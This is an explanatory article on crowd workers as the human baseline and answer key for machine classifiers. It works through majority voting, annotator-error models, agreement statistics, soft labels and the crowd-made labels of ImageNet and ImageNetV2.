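# Crowd workers as the human baseline for machine perception and ranking systems

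## What a crowd baseline is and the three jobs it does

A crowd baseline is a set of answers that researchers collect from crowd workers and use to judge a machine. Crowd workers are people who earn a small fee per task through an online platform. The machine may recognise objects in photographs, rate how alike two things are, or put search results in order. A requester is the researcher or company that posts the tasks and pays for them. For about twenty years, most requesters in this field used Amazon Mechanical Turk, which Amazon closed on 30 September 2026. Prolific is one of the platforms that remain.

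### One task from posting to score

In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected human labels for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of images for testing classifiers. Its test set holds 10,000 colour photographs, each only 32 pixels square, in ten categories such as airplane, cat, dog, ship and truck. The researchers posted the labelling job on Mechanical Turk for $1.50. Each worker practised first, then labelled 200 photographs by clicking one of the ten category names displayed around each image. The job took about 15 minutes, so it paid roughly $6 an hour, or three quarters of a cent per photograph. Every 20 photographs, an obvious one appeared as an attention check, and the researchers dropped the 14 workers who got fewer than 75 per cent of these right.

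Amazon handled the rest of the transaction. As Snow, O'Connor and colleagues explained in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008), a requester set the fee and the number of different accounts that should answer each item, and could limit the task to workers with a good record. The requester then approved the work, sometimes adding a bonus, or rejected it without paying. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026), Kauffman, who once relied on the platform as a full-time job, lists mass rejections of completed work among the problems workers faced.

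The CIFAR-10 job had 2,571 workers, and after the exclusions the researchers had 511,400 clicks, about 51 per photograph. Suppose that 40 of the 51 clicks on one blurry photograph were for "cat" and 11 were for "dog". A researcher can take the most-clicked label, here "cat", as the right answer for each of the 10,000 photographs, run a classifier on them and count the matches. If 9,500 match, the classifier's accuracy is 95 per cent.

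### Answer key, rival score, preference target

In that calculation, the workers supplied the answer key, the reference labels a researcher uses to mark a system's outputs right or wrong. Crowd workers also supplied the keys for many well-known test collections, including ImageNet, a very large set of labelled photographs.

The same clicks could also be used to measure the workers' accuracy. CIFAR-10 already had labels from its makers, so a researcher can grade both the workers and a classifier against those labels and report the two accuracies side by side. A human baseline is the score people get on a task, used for comparison with a machine's. The comparison is fair only if people and machine take the same test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) calls for the same instructions, response format and access to tools, and a broad sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

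Published tests often fall short of this. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduce tests in which a model answers questions about images, and found that 52 gave no human baseline. They then asked people 960 such questions under different viewing conditions. People who saw the image for 80 milliseconds and the question only afterwards got 67 per cent right, while those who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked got 81 per cent. Thirteen of 20 models outscored the first group, and six outscored the second. Whether a model counts as "superhuman" on these questions therefore depends partly on how long people were allowed to look at the images.

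A third job is to supply preferences for a machine to predict. The right answer then depends only on people's judgement. In one of the earliest tasks on Mechanical Turk, described in *Amazon's new Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Ryan, 2005), workers saw the name and address of a business with a set of photographs taken along its street, and picked the best photograph of the business. The more often a system ranks the workers' favourites first, the better it does. Similarity judgements work the same way. People rate "boy" and "lad" as close and "noon" and "string" as unrelated, and a program that scores word pairs succeeds if its scores correlate with theirs. Workers can be careless or unrepresentative of the people the system will serve, but it makes little sense to call their considered majority preference mistaken.

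### Why one set of answers cannot do every job

Problems arise when the same crowd answers supply both the answer key and the human score a machine is compared with. For example, suppose three workers label ten photographs, and the majority answer becomes the key. All three label photographs 1 to 8 correctly. On photograph 9, only worker B is wrong. Photograph 10 shows a wolf, but workers A and B click "dog" and only worker C clicks "wolf", so the key for that photograph is "dog". If a machine labels all ten photographs correctly, the scores are as follows.

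| | Matches with the majority key | Matches with the true answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the three workers | 10 | 9 |
| Worker A | 10 | 9 |
| Worker B | 9 | 8 |
| Worker C | 9 | 10 |
| Flawless machine | 9 | 10 |

The majority vote scores 100 per cent by definition, because the key is a copy of its answers. No machine can beat that score, and a machine can match it only by repeating the majority's mistake about the wolf. The average worker scores 93 per cent against the key but 90 per cent against the truth, because each worker had a vote in the key. The flawless machine scores 90 per cent against the key, so it looks slightly worse than the average worker. The "human score" is 93 per cent if researchers average individual workers and 100 per cent if they take the majority vote, so *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) recommends that they state which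 they used.

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, proposed a way to compare workers with a machine when nobody knows the true answers. They set an upper bound on the workers' accuracy and a lower bound on the machine's. The upper bound comes from how often workers agree with each other. If two workers are each right with probability *p*, and tend to be right on the same items, then both are right, and so agree, at least *p*² of the time, so *p* cannot exceed the square root of their agreement rate. The lower bound is the machine's rate of agreement with the answer key. It holds if, on items where the key is wrong, the machine is more likely to give the true answer than any particular wrong one. If the machine's lower bound is higher than the workers' upper bound, the machine is more accurate than the average worker.

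In the wolf example, pairs of workers agree in 26 of 30 comparisons, or 87 per cent. The workers' ceiling is the square root of that, 93 per cent, and the machine's floor is 90, so the method cannot certify even a flawless machine. Using more workers helps. Xu and his co-authors tested this on computer-drawn pictures of 20 to 40 coloured shapes, for which the true answer (the most common colour or shape) was known. Ten Mechanical Turk workers labelled 100 pictures for each question. The average worker was right 84 per cent of the time on colour and 54 per cent on shape. A well-trained detector exceeded the workers' ceiling once the answer key combined labels from more than four workers on colour and more than six on shape.

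The condition on the machine is the weak point. A model trained on labels from the same sort of crowd may have learned the crowd's mistakes, in which case its agreement with the key overstates its accuracy. Xu and colleagues advise requesters to check the assumptions against a small set of true labels where they can get one.

### How the practice spread

Amazon (2005) announced Mechanical Turk on 2 November 2005, saying that people still far outperformed the most powerful computers at identifying objects in photographs, "something children can do even before they learn to speak". The service let a program put a question to a person and use the reply, reversing the usual arrangement in which a person asks a computer to do something. ACM Queue explained that the program handled the exchange like any other call to a remote computer. The name came from an eighteenth-century chess-playing "automaton"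 with a human player hidden in the cabinet. Four months after the launch, an Amazon vice president was still presenting the service to developers as a way to do what computers did badly. His examples included telling a human face from a nearby bush (MIT Technology Review, *Pennies for Web Jobs*, 2006).

Researchers soon saw that Mechanical Turk could also supply the large numbers of labelled examples that machine learning needs. Expert labels were slow and expensive to get. Sorokin and Forsyth (2008), in *Utility data annotation with Amazon Mechanical Turk*, reported that the platform delivered labels quickly and relatively cheaply, and that requesters could check and control their quality.

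A study by Snow and colleagues persuaded many people in language research. They took five tasks that experts had already labeled, posted the same items on Mechanical Turk, and collected ten independent answers per item. They pooled the workers' answers, averaging numbers and taking a majority vote on choices, and compared the results with the experts' labels. For ratings, they measured correlation, where 1 is perfect correspondence and 0 is none.

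| Task | Items | Ten pooled workers against expert or earlier labels | Point of comparison | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the emotions in a headline | 100 headlines, 7 ratings each | correlation 0.69 | one expert: 0.60 | $2.00 |
| Rate the similarity of two words | 30 pairs | correlation 0.952 | an earlier repeat with ten people: 0.958 | $0.20 |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 800 pairs | 89.7% match | experts agreed with each other on 91–96% | $8.00 |
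| Decide which of two events came first | 462 pairs | 94% match | no comparable expert figure | $13.86 |
| Choose the meaning of "president" | 177 passages | 99.4% match | no expert figure | $1.76 |

Workers produced 21,690 labels in total, for $25.82. On the headlines, a single worker did worse than a single expert, with an average correlation of 0.43 against 0.58, but pooling the labels of four workers was enough on average to equal one expert. The number needed varied by emotion. Two workers were enough for anger and nine for surprise, while even ten did not reach the expert's level for fear. In the "president" task, the pooled workers differed from the key once, over a sentence about the Egyptian president. Nine of the ten had voted against the expert label, which turned out to be wrong.

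These results are strong for the tasks they cover, but they give little reason to expect the same of a task that needs training. The researchers picked tasks that they thought untrained people could learn, with answers that were a choice or a number. They could directly count how many workers equal one expert only for the headline ratings.

Crowd labelling still spread widely. In 2010, workshop organisers gave 35 teams $100 each in Mechanical Turk credit to spend on a labelling task of their choice. The overview paper, *Creating Speech and Language Data With Amazon Mechanical Turk*, cites low cost and a workforce of adjustable size as the attraction. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) credits Snow's study with driving the adoption of crowd labels for training sets and benchmarks. Of the 100 researchers in its survey who had collected free-text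 answers from crowds, 58 had done so to evaluate model outputs.

The economics of crowd labeling look different now that machines can label text. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took classification tasks from 14 political science studies and gave the same written rules to 13 language models, 165 crowd workers and three careful coders (themselves). Recent models agreed with the three coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other, while the crowd workers agreed with the coders markedly less. The crowd judged only 20 texts per study, half of them chosen because the models disagreed about them, so the size of the gap may not carry over to an ordinary sample of texts. Still, the crowd was the cheap substitute for an expert in 2008, and it no longer looks like the best one for tasks like these.

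### Ground truth, reliability and validity

All of these comparisons depend on some notion of the correct answer. Ground truth is the true value that a label is meant to capture. If the animal in a photograph is a wolf, the ground truth is "wolf" even if workers label it a dog. Researchers often use the phrase more loosely to mean whatever is in the answer key. Peterson and colleagues put it in quotation marks because the "true" category of an image is commonly just the label that most people chose or that the makers of the dataset assigned. Nakamura and colleagues point out that when a model and a human label differ, the model may be wrong, the label may be wrong, or the item and the instructions may allow more than one defensible answer.

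Reliability is whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Researchers usually estimate the reliability of crowd labels from agreement, which is how often different workers give the same answer to the same item, sometimes corrected for matches expected by chance. Better instructions can raise agreement. When Nakamura and his co-authors rewrote the rules for one of their tasks, agreement among the three coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

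A measurement is valid if it captures what it is meant to capture, and a reliable measurement may not be valid. Counting how often the word *security* appears in a speech gives the same number every time but may miss what the speech is about. If all three workers in the earlier example had called the wolf a dog, and a new set of workers had done the same the next day, the label would have been reliable but wrong. Agreement is often easier to measure than ground truth, so it is tempting to report agreement as evidence that labels are correct.

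How much this matters depends on the input. Ordinary content here means inputs that most people recognise at a glance and label alike. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, analysed the CIFAR-10 clicks and found that workers largely agreed on most of the 10,000 photographs but split on a minority, between cats and dogs, deer and horses, and cars and trucks. When nearly everyone clicks the correct label, a single worker's label, the majority label and the ground truth are the same, so it hardly matters which of them a researcher calls the human baseline. The researchers chose tiny, blurry photographs because sharp pictures of clearly distinct objects produce too few disagreements to study. Whether a picture counts as ordinary therefore depends on what it shows, its quality and who is looking.

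## How several workers' answers become one label

When workers disagree about a photograph, its label in the answer key depends on the requester's choices: how to word the instructions, which workers to admit, how to check them, how many answers to collect for each item, and how to combine those answers.

### Instructions, workers and checks

Tamuz, Liu and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel*, asked Mechanical Turk workers which of two pictures was more like a third. Workers complained and asked what "similar" meant. If the third picture shows a white man and the two choices show a black man and a white woman, a worker who looks at skin colour first and a worker who looks at sex first will give opposite answers, though neither is careless. For pictures of neckties, the researchers therefore asked workers which of two ties would be the best substitute for one that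 a shopper had found out of stock. They did not measure how much this wording changed the answers, but it did change the question, since the best substitute for a tie need not be the one that looks most like it.

Requesters can screen workers by their record and then test them. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) looked for people who could grade machine-written summaries of articles. They admitted only workers in the United States with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99 per cent. The 200 who took part read definitions and examples, restated the instructions in their own words, and graded three summaries that the researchers had already graded. The last summary came with a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers, and 62 workers failed this attention check. Only 26 passed it and made no more than one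 grading mistake, and 12 of those finished a further hour of work. The search cost $514, about $43 for each worker kept.

A gold question is an item to which the requester already knows the answer, mixed in with the rest so that workers cannot tell it apart. Tamuz and his co-authors put 50 comparisons in each task, ten of which were gold questions. Their first trials had produced many seemingly random answers, mostly from a handful of people, and the gold questions greatly reduced the cheating. Ten gold questions are enough to screen out nearly all random clickers. With a pass mark of nine, a person who clicks at random between two options would pass about 1 per cent of the time, while a conscientious worker who is right on 95 per cent of easy questions would fail about 9 per cent of the time.

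Tamuz's team took its gold answers from comparisons on which workers had agreed overwhelmingly. Checking workers against these answers reveals who answers differently from the crowd, but not mistakes that the whole crowd makes.

### The arithmetic of majority voting

According to *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), requesters commonly collect three to five answers per item and merge them into one before releasing the data. The simplest method is to take the most common answer.

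Suppose that five workers choose between two labels, that each is right 80 per cent of the time, and that they err independently. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

- all five are right with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.3277
- exactly four are right with probability 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.4096
- exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.2048

The sum is 0.942, so the majority label is right 94.2 per cent of the time. The multipliers 5 and 10 count the ways to pick which workers are wrong.

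On a misleading item, each worker might be right only 40 per cent of the time. The same sum then gives 0.0102 + 0.0768 + 0.2304 = 0.317, so the majority is right 31.7 per cent of the time, less often than a single worker. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give the general formula and show that extra workers help only if each is right more than half the time. Below one half, every extra pair of workers makes the majority less accurate.

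| Each worker is right | 1 worker | 3 workers | 5 workers | 11 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 90.0% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.97% |
| 80% | 80.0% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.8% |
| 60% | 60.0% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 75.3% |
| 40% | 40.0% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 24.7% |

With ten labels, as in CIFAR-10, the right label can win with 40 per cent of the clicks if the wrong clicks are spread over the other nine. If the wrong clicks all go to one label, that label wins, and the bottom row of the table applies again.

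Independence means that one worker's mistake on an item does not make another worker's mistake on it more likely. Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian (2018), in *Fast Dawid-Skene*, defend the assumption by arguing that crowd workers generally do not know each other and cannot see each other's answers. That rules out copying but not shared misconceptions, since people who have never met can still mistake the same wolf for a dog.

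Shared mistakes can do a lot of damage even when average accuracy looks good. Suppose that workers label 90 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly but only 40 per cent of misleading ones, and that a fifth of the photographs are misleading. Their overall accuracy is 80 per cent, and a requester who knows only that figure would expect a majority vote of five workers to be right 94.2 per cent of the time. The vote is actually right 85.7 per cent of the time, because it is correct on 99.1 per cent of the ordinary photographs but only 31.7 per cent of the misleading ones. With eleven workers, accuracy drops to 84.9 per cent. As more are added, it falls back towards 80 per cent, because the majority becomes almost certain to be right on every ordinary photograph and wrong on every misleading one. Adding workers therefore does not correct the labels of deceptive or specialised pictures on which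 most people make the same mistake.

Voting also ignores what a requester may know about individual workers. If three workers are right 60, 75 and 90 per cent of the time, their majority is right 85.5 per cent of the time, so the requester would do better to ask only the best one. But it is hard to identify the best worker without an answer key.

### Estimating the workers and the labels together

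Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for medicine, where several doctors might record different things about one patient and nobody had the true answer. Their method estimates a confusion matrix for each observer, a table of how often that person gives each answer for each true category. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, a chapter of the user's guide to the statistical software Stan, compares people who label data to diagnostic tests. A mammogram catches most cancers but raises many false alarms, whereas a puncture biopsy raises few false alarms but misses more cancers, so a doctor who knows this reads the two results differently.

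The true labels and the workers' confusion matrices must each be estimated from the other, so the method starts from a guess and alternates between the two.

| Photographs | Worker A | Worker B | Worker C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| 4 | dog | dog | wolf | dog |
| 5, 6, 7 | dog | wolf | wolf | wolf |
| 8, 9, 10 | wolf | dog | wolf | wolf |

The first step is to treat the majority labels, four dogs and six wolves, as correct for now and tally each worker's clicks against them.

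| | On the 4 "dogs" | On the 6 "wolves" |
|---|---|---|
| Worker A | dog 100%, wolf 0% | dog 50%, wolf 50% |
| Worker B | dog 100%, wolf 0% | dog 50%, wolf 50% |
| Worker C | dog 75%, wolf 25% | dog 0%, wolf 100% |

The second step uses these rates to reconsider each photograph. On photograph 4, workers A and B clicked "dog" and worker C clicked "wolf". For each possible truth, multiply how common that animal is by the chance of each worker's click:

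- if it is a dog: 0.4 × 1 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.10
- if it is a wolf: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.15

Dividing each by their sum gives a 40 per cent chance of a dog and a 60 per cent chance of a wolf, so the label becomes "wolf" even though two of the three workers clicked "dog". Those two clicks are weak evidence because workers A and B also click "dog" on half the wolves. The other nine labels don't change. In the next round, photograph 4 counts as 0.6 of a wolf and 0.4 of a dog, and the new rates raise the chance of a wolf to 83 per cent. Further rounds bring it close to 100 per cent.

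A faster version by Sinha and his co-authors sets every label to its most likely value after each round. It ran up to eight times as fast, with similar accuracy.

The near-certainty about photograph 4 may be unwarranted, since no one has looked at the animal again. It rests on a few clicks and on the assumption that, given the true animal, the workers err independently. If worker C misclicked, the method has turned a correct label into a wrong one. And because the method starts from the majority answer, a misconception that most workers share distorts the confusion matrices, so those who hold it look accurate and the one worker who knows better looks unreliable.

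With more data, the method has advantages over a vote. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, note that it ignores a worker who clicks "dog" nine times in ten whatever the picture shows, since those clicks are equally likely for either animal. It can also use a worker who is always wrong, because when there are only two labels, those answers are as informative as perfect ones. They applied it to the meanings of 45 words in context, with up to 25 crowd workers per sentence. It gave confident labels for most sentences, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, at less than half the cost of the trained annotators. But the method estimates that confidence itself, so the estimate depends on the method's assumptions. *To Aggregate or Not?* (2022) added artificial errors to CIFAR-10, so it could compare results with the true labels. Methods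 of this type often left fewer wrong labels than majority voting did, but took much longer to run.

### Agreement corrected for chance

Raw agreement between workers can mislead, because two people who click at random will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose that two workers label the same 100 photographs, both clicking "dog" on 45 and "wolf" on 35. They agree 80 per cent of the time. In all, the first worker clicked "dog" 60 times and the second 50 times. If each had scattered those clicks at random, they would have matched on "dog" for 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 per cent of photographs and on "wolf" for 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 per cent, which makes 50 per cent. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

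(0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Error consistency applies the same correction for chance to whether two observers are right or wrong on each item. Researchers use it to compare people's mistakes with a machine's.

Krippendorff's alpha estimates chance agreement from everyone's pooled labels. Here the pool is 55 per cent "dog" and 45 per cent "wolf", so chance agreement is 50.5 per cent and alpha is also about 0.60. Unlike kappa, which compares two people who labelled the same items, alpha works for any number of workers, even when each labels only some of the items, as crowd workers usually do. On a rating scale, it can also treat a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5.

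Both measures can be low even when workers are accurate, if one label dominates. Suppose that all 100 photographs show dogs, and that two workers each click "wolf" by mistake on five, with no overlap between their mistakes. Each worker is 95 per cent accurate, and they agree on 90 photographs. But chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 per cent, so kappa is −0.05, slightly below the zero expected from chance. Passonneau and Carpenter conclude that labels can be good without high chance-corrected agreement. They also point out that two workers who always choose the wrong one of two labels agree perfectly.

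### Why agreement does not show validity

Agreement among workers does not establish that they are grading correctly. In Zhang and colleagues' search for good graders, eight of the 12 chosen workers completed a final task, scoring how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.53, against 0.08 for workers who had not gone through the selection. The researchers then compared the chosen workers' typical scores with those of experts on 50 questions and found a correlation of 0.03. The margin of error ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the true correlation could be substantial or negative.

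Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on label quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They argue that labelling is a form of measurement, and that requesters who rely on agreement check only part of its reliability and none of its validity. Workers can agree because they misread the instructions in the same way. The review separates five sources of trouble, each with its own remedy. The table illustrates them with animal photographs.

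| Source | What goes wrong | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The worker does not follow the instructions | A tired worker clicks "dog" on a clear picture of a wolf | Retrain, give feedback or remove workers |
| Ambiguity | The instructions do not settle the answer | No rule covers a cross between a wolf and a dog | Improve the instructions or the categories |
| Impossibility | The item does not contain the answer | The animal is a grey smudge | Process the data again or drop the item |
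| Subjectivity | The answer depends on personal values or beliefs | Workers rate how frightening the animal looks | Improve the instructions or the categories |
| Annotator identity | The wrong sort of person, or no person, answers | A language model answers a question about human preferences | Filter who can answer |

A requester cannot tell from a low kappa which of these caused it. If the instructions are ambiguous, removing the workers who disagree leaves the ambiguity in place and penalises people who did nothing wrong. Harvey and her co-authors report that managers of labelling projects have refused to pay large numbers of workers when agreement was low. It can be even harder to notice when labels come from a language model instead of people, because copies of one model may agree with each other very well.

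Pursuing agreement can make a measurement less valid. One interviewee's team labelled trial transcripts for sexual stereotyping of women. Witnesses and lawyers interrupted each other, so the team could not agree on whether to mark each sentence or a whole exchange. They chose longer stretches of text, expecting agreement to rise. As a result, a stereotype repeated three times in one exchange counted only once, although repetition helps sway a jury. Other interviewees said they aimed for high agreement because outside readers expected it, though they doubted that it was the best sign of quality.

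Requesters can also give a worker the same item again some weeks later. A worker who gives the same answer both times, and differs from the others, probably holds a different view, while one who switches may have been guessing. Harvey and colleagues cite a survey of more than 80,000 papers on language technology in which only 56 reported such a test. Requesters can also compare a sample of labels with better evidence, such as a zoologist's identification of a wolf, but no such authority exists for a rating of how frightening the wolf looks.

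### One clean label or all the answers

Whether to merge the answers depends on why the workers disagree. An answer key with one label per item is easy to use and lets anyone compute accuracy. Several researchers Harvey's team interviewed thought that some of their items were truly ambiguous, but merged the answers anyway because the next stage of their project required a single label.

Merging also helps when disagreement is only noise. *Quantity vs Quality* (2022) trained networks on data with various amounts of labelling error. At every level, networks trained on majority labels did better than those trained on all the raw answers, which contained many wrong labels that the network first had to learn to ignore. The drawback is that a majority label doesn't show whether the vote was three to two or five to none.

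A single label can hide disagreement among workers, as the CIFAR-10 clicks that Peterson and colleagues collected show. The blurry photograph received 40 clicks for "cat" and 11 for "dog". A hard label records only "cat", while a soft label records 78 per cent "cat" and 22 per cent "dog". If one classifier gives the photograph an 80 per cent chance of being a cat and 20 per cent of being a dog, and another gives 99 and 1, both are right against the hard label. Cross-entropy penalises a classifier for giving low probability to the labels that occur. Measured against the hard label, it is 0.22 for the first classifier and 0.01 for the second, which rewards the overconfident one. Measured against the soft label, it is 0.52 for the first and 1.00 for the second, so the first does better.

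Peterson's team trained eight types of image classifier on these photographs, once with hard labels and once with soft ones. They tested them on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs outside the labelled set, and on less familiar pictures in which, for example, a gazelle counted as a deer and a zebra as a horse. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5 to 84.5 per cent on the first set and from 49.4 to 51.4 per cent on the second. The classifiers also became much less confident when they were wrong, and their second guesses improved. The gains in accuracy are small, and the classifiers, which learned from only 9,000 photographs at a time, scored well below the best of the day. Soft labels also took about 51 clicks per photograph, and a requester could have used the same clicks to buy single labels for about 51 times as many pictures.

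*How many labelers do you have?* (2022) gives a theoretical comparison of learning from all the workers' answers and learning from majority labels. If the type of model suits the data, learning from all the answers gives better results, and the model's confidence matches its accuracy more closely. If the model suits the data badly, majority labels are safer, although learning from them takes more data.

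For judgements about meaning, humour or morals, a single label may not reflect people's answers at all. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) took 30 items from each of nine tests of social and common-sense reasoning and gave them to 117 people on Prolific. On average, people's answers matched the official label 69.7 per cent of the time, but on a test of whether a remark is supportive, the figure was 45 per cent, which is worse than chance. One remark labelled "unsupportive" got an average rating of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness. A machine that scored full marks on this test would differ from most people, so Ying and colleagues recommend scoring machines meant to be human-like against the whole distribution of people's answers. They exempt tasks such as proving theorems, where a correct answer exists and copying human error would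 be pointless.

Estimating the distribution of answers takes more answers per item than finding the majority. Pandita and colleagues simulated comparisons between two artificial models, one of which had 30 per cent of its answers randomly altered. For 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety, telling the models apart by their majority labels took 5,000 ratings. Comparing the full spread of ratings took only 1,000, but the best arrangement was 100 ratings on each of ten conversations. For a collection of social media comments, however, one rating per comment was best for comparing accuracy. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) similarly found that rankings of systems were more stable when each document received one rating than when half as many documents received two each. That study had at most three ratings per item, so it could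 not test the large numbers that a full distribution requires.

When a requester publishes every worker's answer, others can compute the majority label later or use the full split, such as 40 to 11 in favor of "cat", which they couldn't recover from the label alone.

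## Crowd labels as the answer key: the case of ImageNet

ImageNet's answer key gives each photograph a single label from a list of 1,000 categories, such as pier, cucumber and sidewinder. The labels date from 2012. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) says that most researchers still use them, and that papers on visual recognition report accuracy against them more often than any other measure. Crowd workers approved the labels but never chose them from the full list of categories.

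### How a photograph got its label

Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe the process. The categories come from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. For each category, the researchers took these steps:

1. They typed its names into several image search engines. To get more results, they added words from the broader category, so for "whippet" they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.
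2. They showed the results to workers on Mechanical Turk, with a definition of the category and a link to Wikipedia. Workers confirmed every picture that contained a whippet, whatever else was in it.
3. They had at least ten workers vote on a first sample of pictures, to learn how much agreement the category required. Five voters might be necessary for a Burmese cat, and far fewer for a cat.
4. They collected votes on the other pictures until they were confident enough about each one, and kept those with a "convincing majority".

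The ImageNet benchmark has about 1.28 million photographs for training classifiers, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. Its makers keep the test labels secret, so most researchers test on the validation photographs instead.

The search query set the label before any worker saw the picture. A worker could reject the label but could not suggest a better one. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that workers did not know what the other categories were. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and a non-expert who sees a terrier and a definition of one breed has little reason to reject that label. The answer key therefore contains a feather boa labelled "quill" and a school bus labelled "passenger car", labels that look reasonable to someone who hasn't seen the alternatives.

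To test this, Tsipras and his co-authors took 10,000 validation photographs and used ten classifiers to suggest other labels for each. They then asked workers about each label separately, as ImageNet's makers had done. Even when a photograph showed only one object, workers often accepted several labels that could not all be correct. In such cases, the search engine's results had determined the ImageNet label, and the workers had only approved it.

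ImageNet's makers checked 1,500 of the test photographs and found five mistakes, an accuracy of 99.7 per cent. Later checks found far more mistakes. If the makers looked at one label at a time, as the workers did, they were likely to miss the same mistakes.

### Photographs with several right answers

A correct label can also be a poor answer key when a photograph contains several objects. Tsipras's team next showed workers the most plausible labels for each photograph together and asked them to choose one label for each object and identify the main object. More than a fifth of the photographs contained objects from at least two categories. In 650 of these 2,156 photographs, most workers chose a main object other than the one in ImageNet's key. For example, photographs labeled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, often show the military uniform below the helmet more prominently, and "military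 uniform" is also a category.

Multi-label accuracy deals with this by counting any label that is valid for the image as correct. If a photograph shows a desk, a monitor and a keyboard, a classifier gets credit for naming any of them, even if the original key says only "monitor". Classifiers did more than ten points worse on photographs with several objects than on the rest under ordinary scoring, but the difference almost vanished under multi-label scoring. Much of the difference had therefore come from penalising correct answers.

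Researchers compute multi-label accuracy in different ways. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) uses a common method, which drops problematic photographs, accepts labels marked "unclear" as well as correct ones, and averages the accuracy of each category. Some categories are near-duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and the experts who relabelled photographs for *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) merged overlapping categories. Multi-label scores are not comparable with ordinary ones, because a longer list of accepted labels is easier to match.

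### Selection frequency and the ImageNetV2 dispute

Selection frequency is the share of workers who say an image belongs to a category. If eight of ten workers click an image when asked for goldfish, its selection frequency for "goldfish" is 0.8. A low figure suggests the image is confusing or the label is wrong.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes a second test set built using this measure. Researchers had been tuning classifiers on the same validation photographs for almost a decade, so the classifiers' scores might have become inflated. The new set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site that had also supplied pictures for the original. Recht's team reused the original instructions and showed each grid of 48 pictures to at least ten workers. They mixed original photographs into the grids so that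 the same workers judged both sets. For each category, they then drew ten new photographs whose selection frequencies matched those of the originals, and removed wrong labels by hand.

Every classifier did worse on the new set, typically by 11 to 14 points. The accuracy of the one that did best on the original set fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent. The ranking hardly changed, and each point of improvement on the original set came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one. Tuning to the original set therefore seemed an unlikely cause of the drop, since it should have hurt the newest classifiers most. Recht and his co-authors concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, and drew two more samples from the same pool to see how much the choice of photographs mattered.

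| How they chose the new photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original set |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original photographs | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The photographs in all three samples had correct labels, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points depending on how readily workers had accepted them. But the original photographs had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so by this measure the matched sample was no harder than the original.

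Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argued that the matching itself was at fault. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how many workers in general would accept a picture, and the same estimate means different things in different collections. Suppose that there are just two kinds of photograph: clear ones, which 90 per cent of workers would accept, and confusing ones, which 50 per cent would accept. The original set has already been through a filter, so 80 per cent of it is clear. Only 20 per cent of the raw Flickr pool is clear. Now take photographs that exactly eight of ten workers accepted. A clear one gets this result 19.4 per cent of the time and a confusing one 4.4 per cent. The chance that such a photograph is clear is:

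- in the original set: (0.8 × 0.194) / (0.8 × 0.194 + 0.2 × 0.044) = 95 per cent
- in the Flickr pool: (0.2 × 0.194) / (0.2 × 0.194 + 0.8 × 0.044) = 52 per cent

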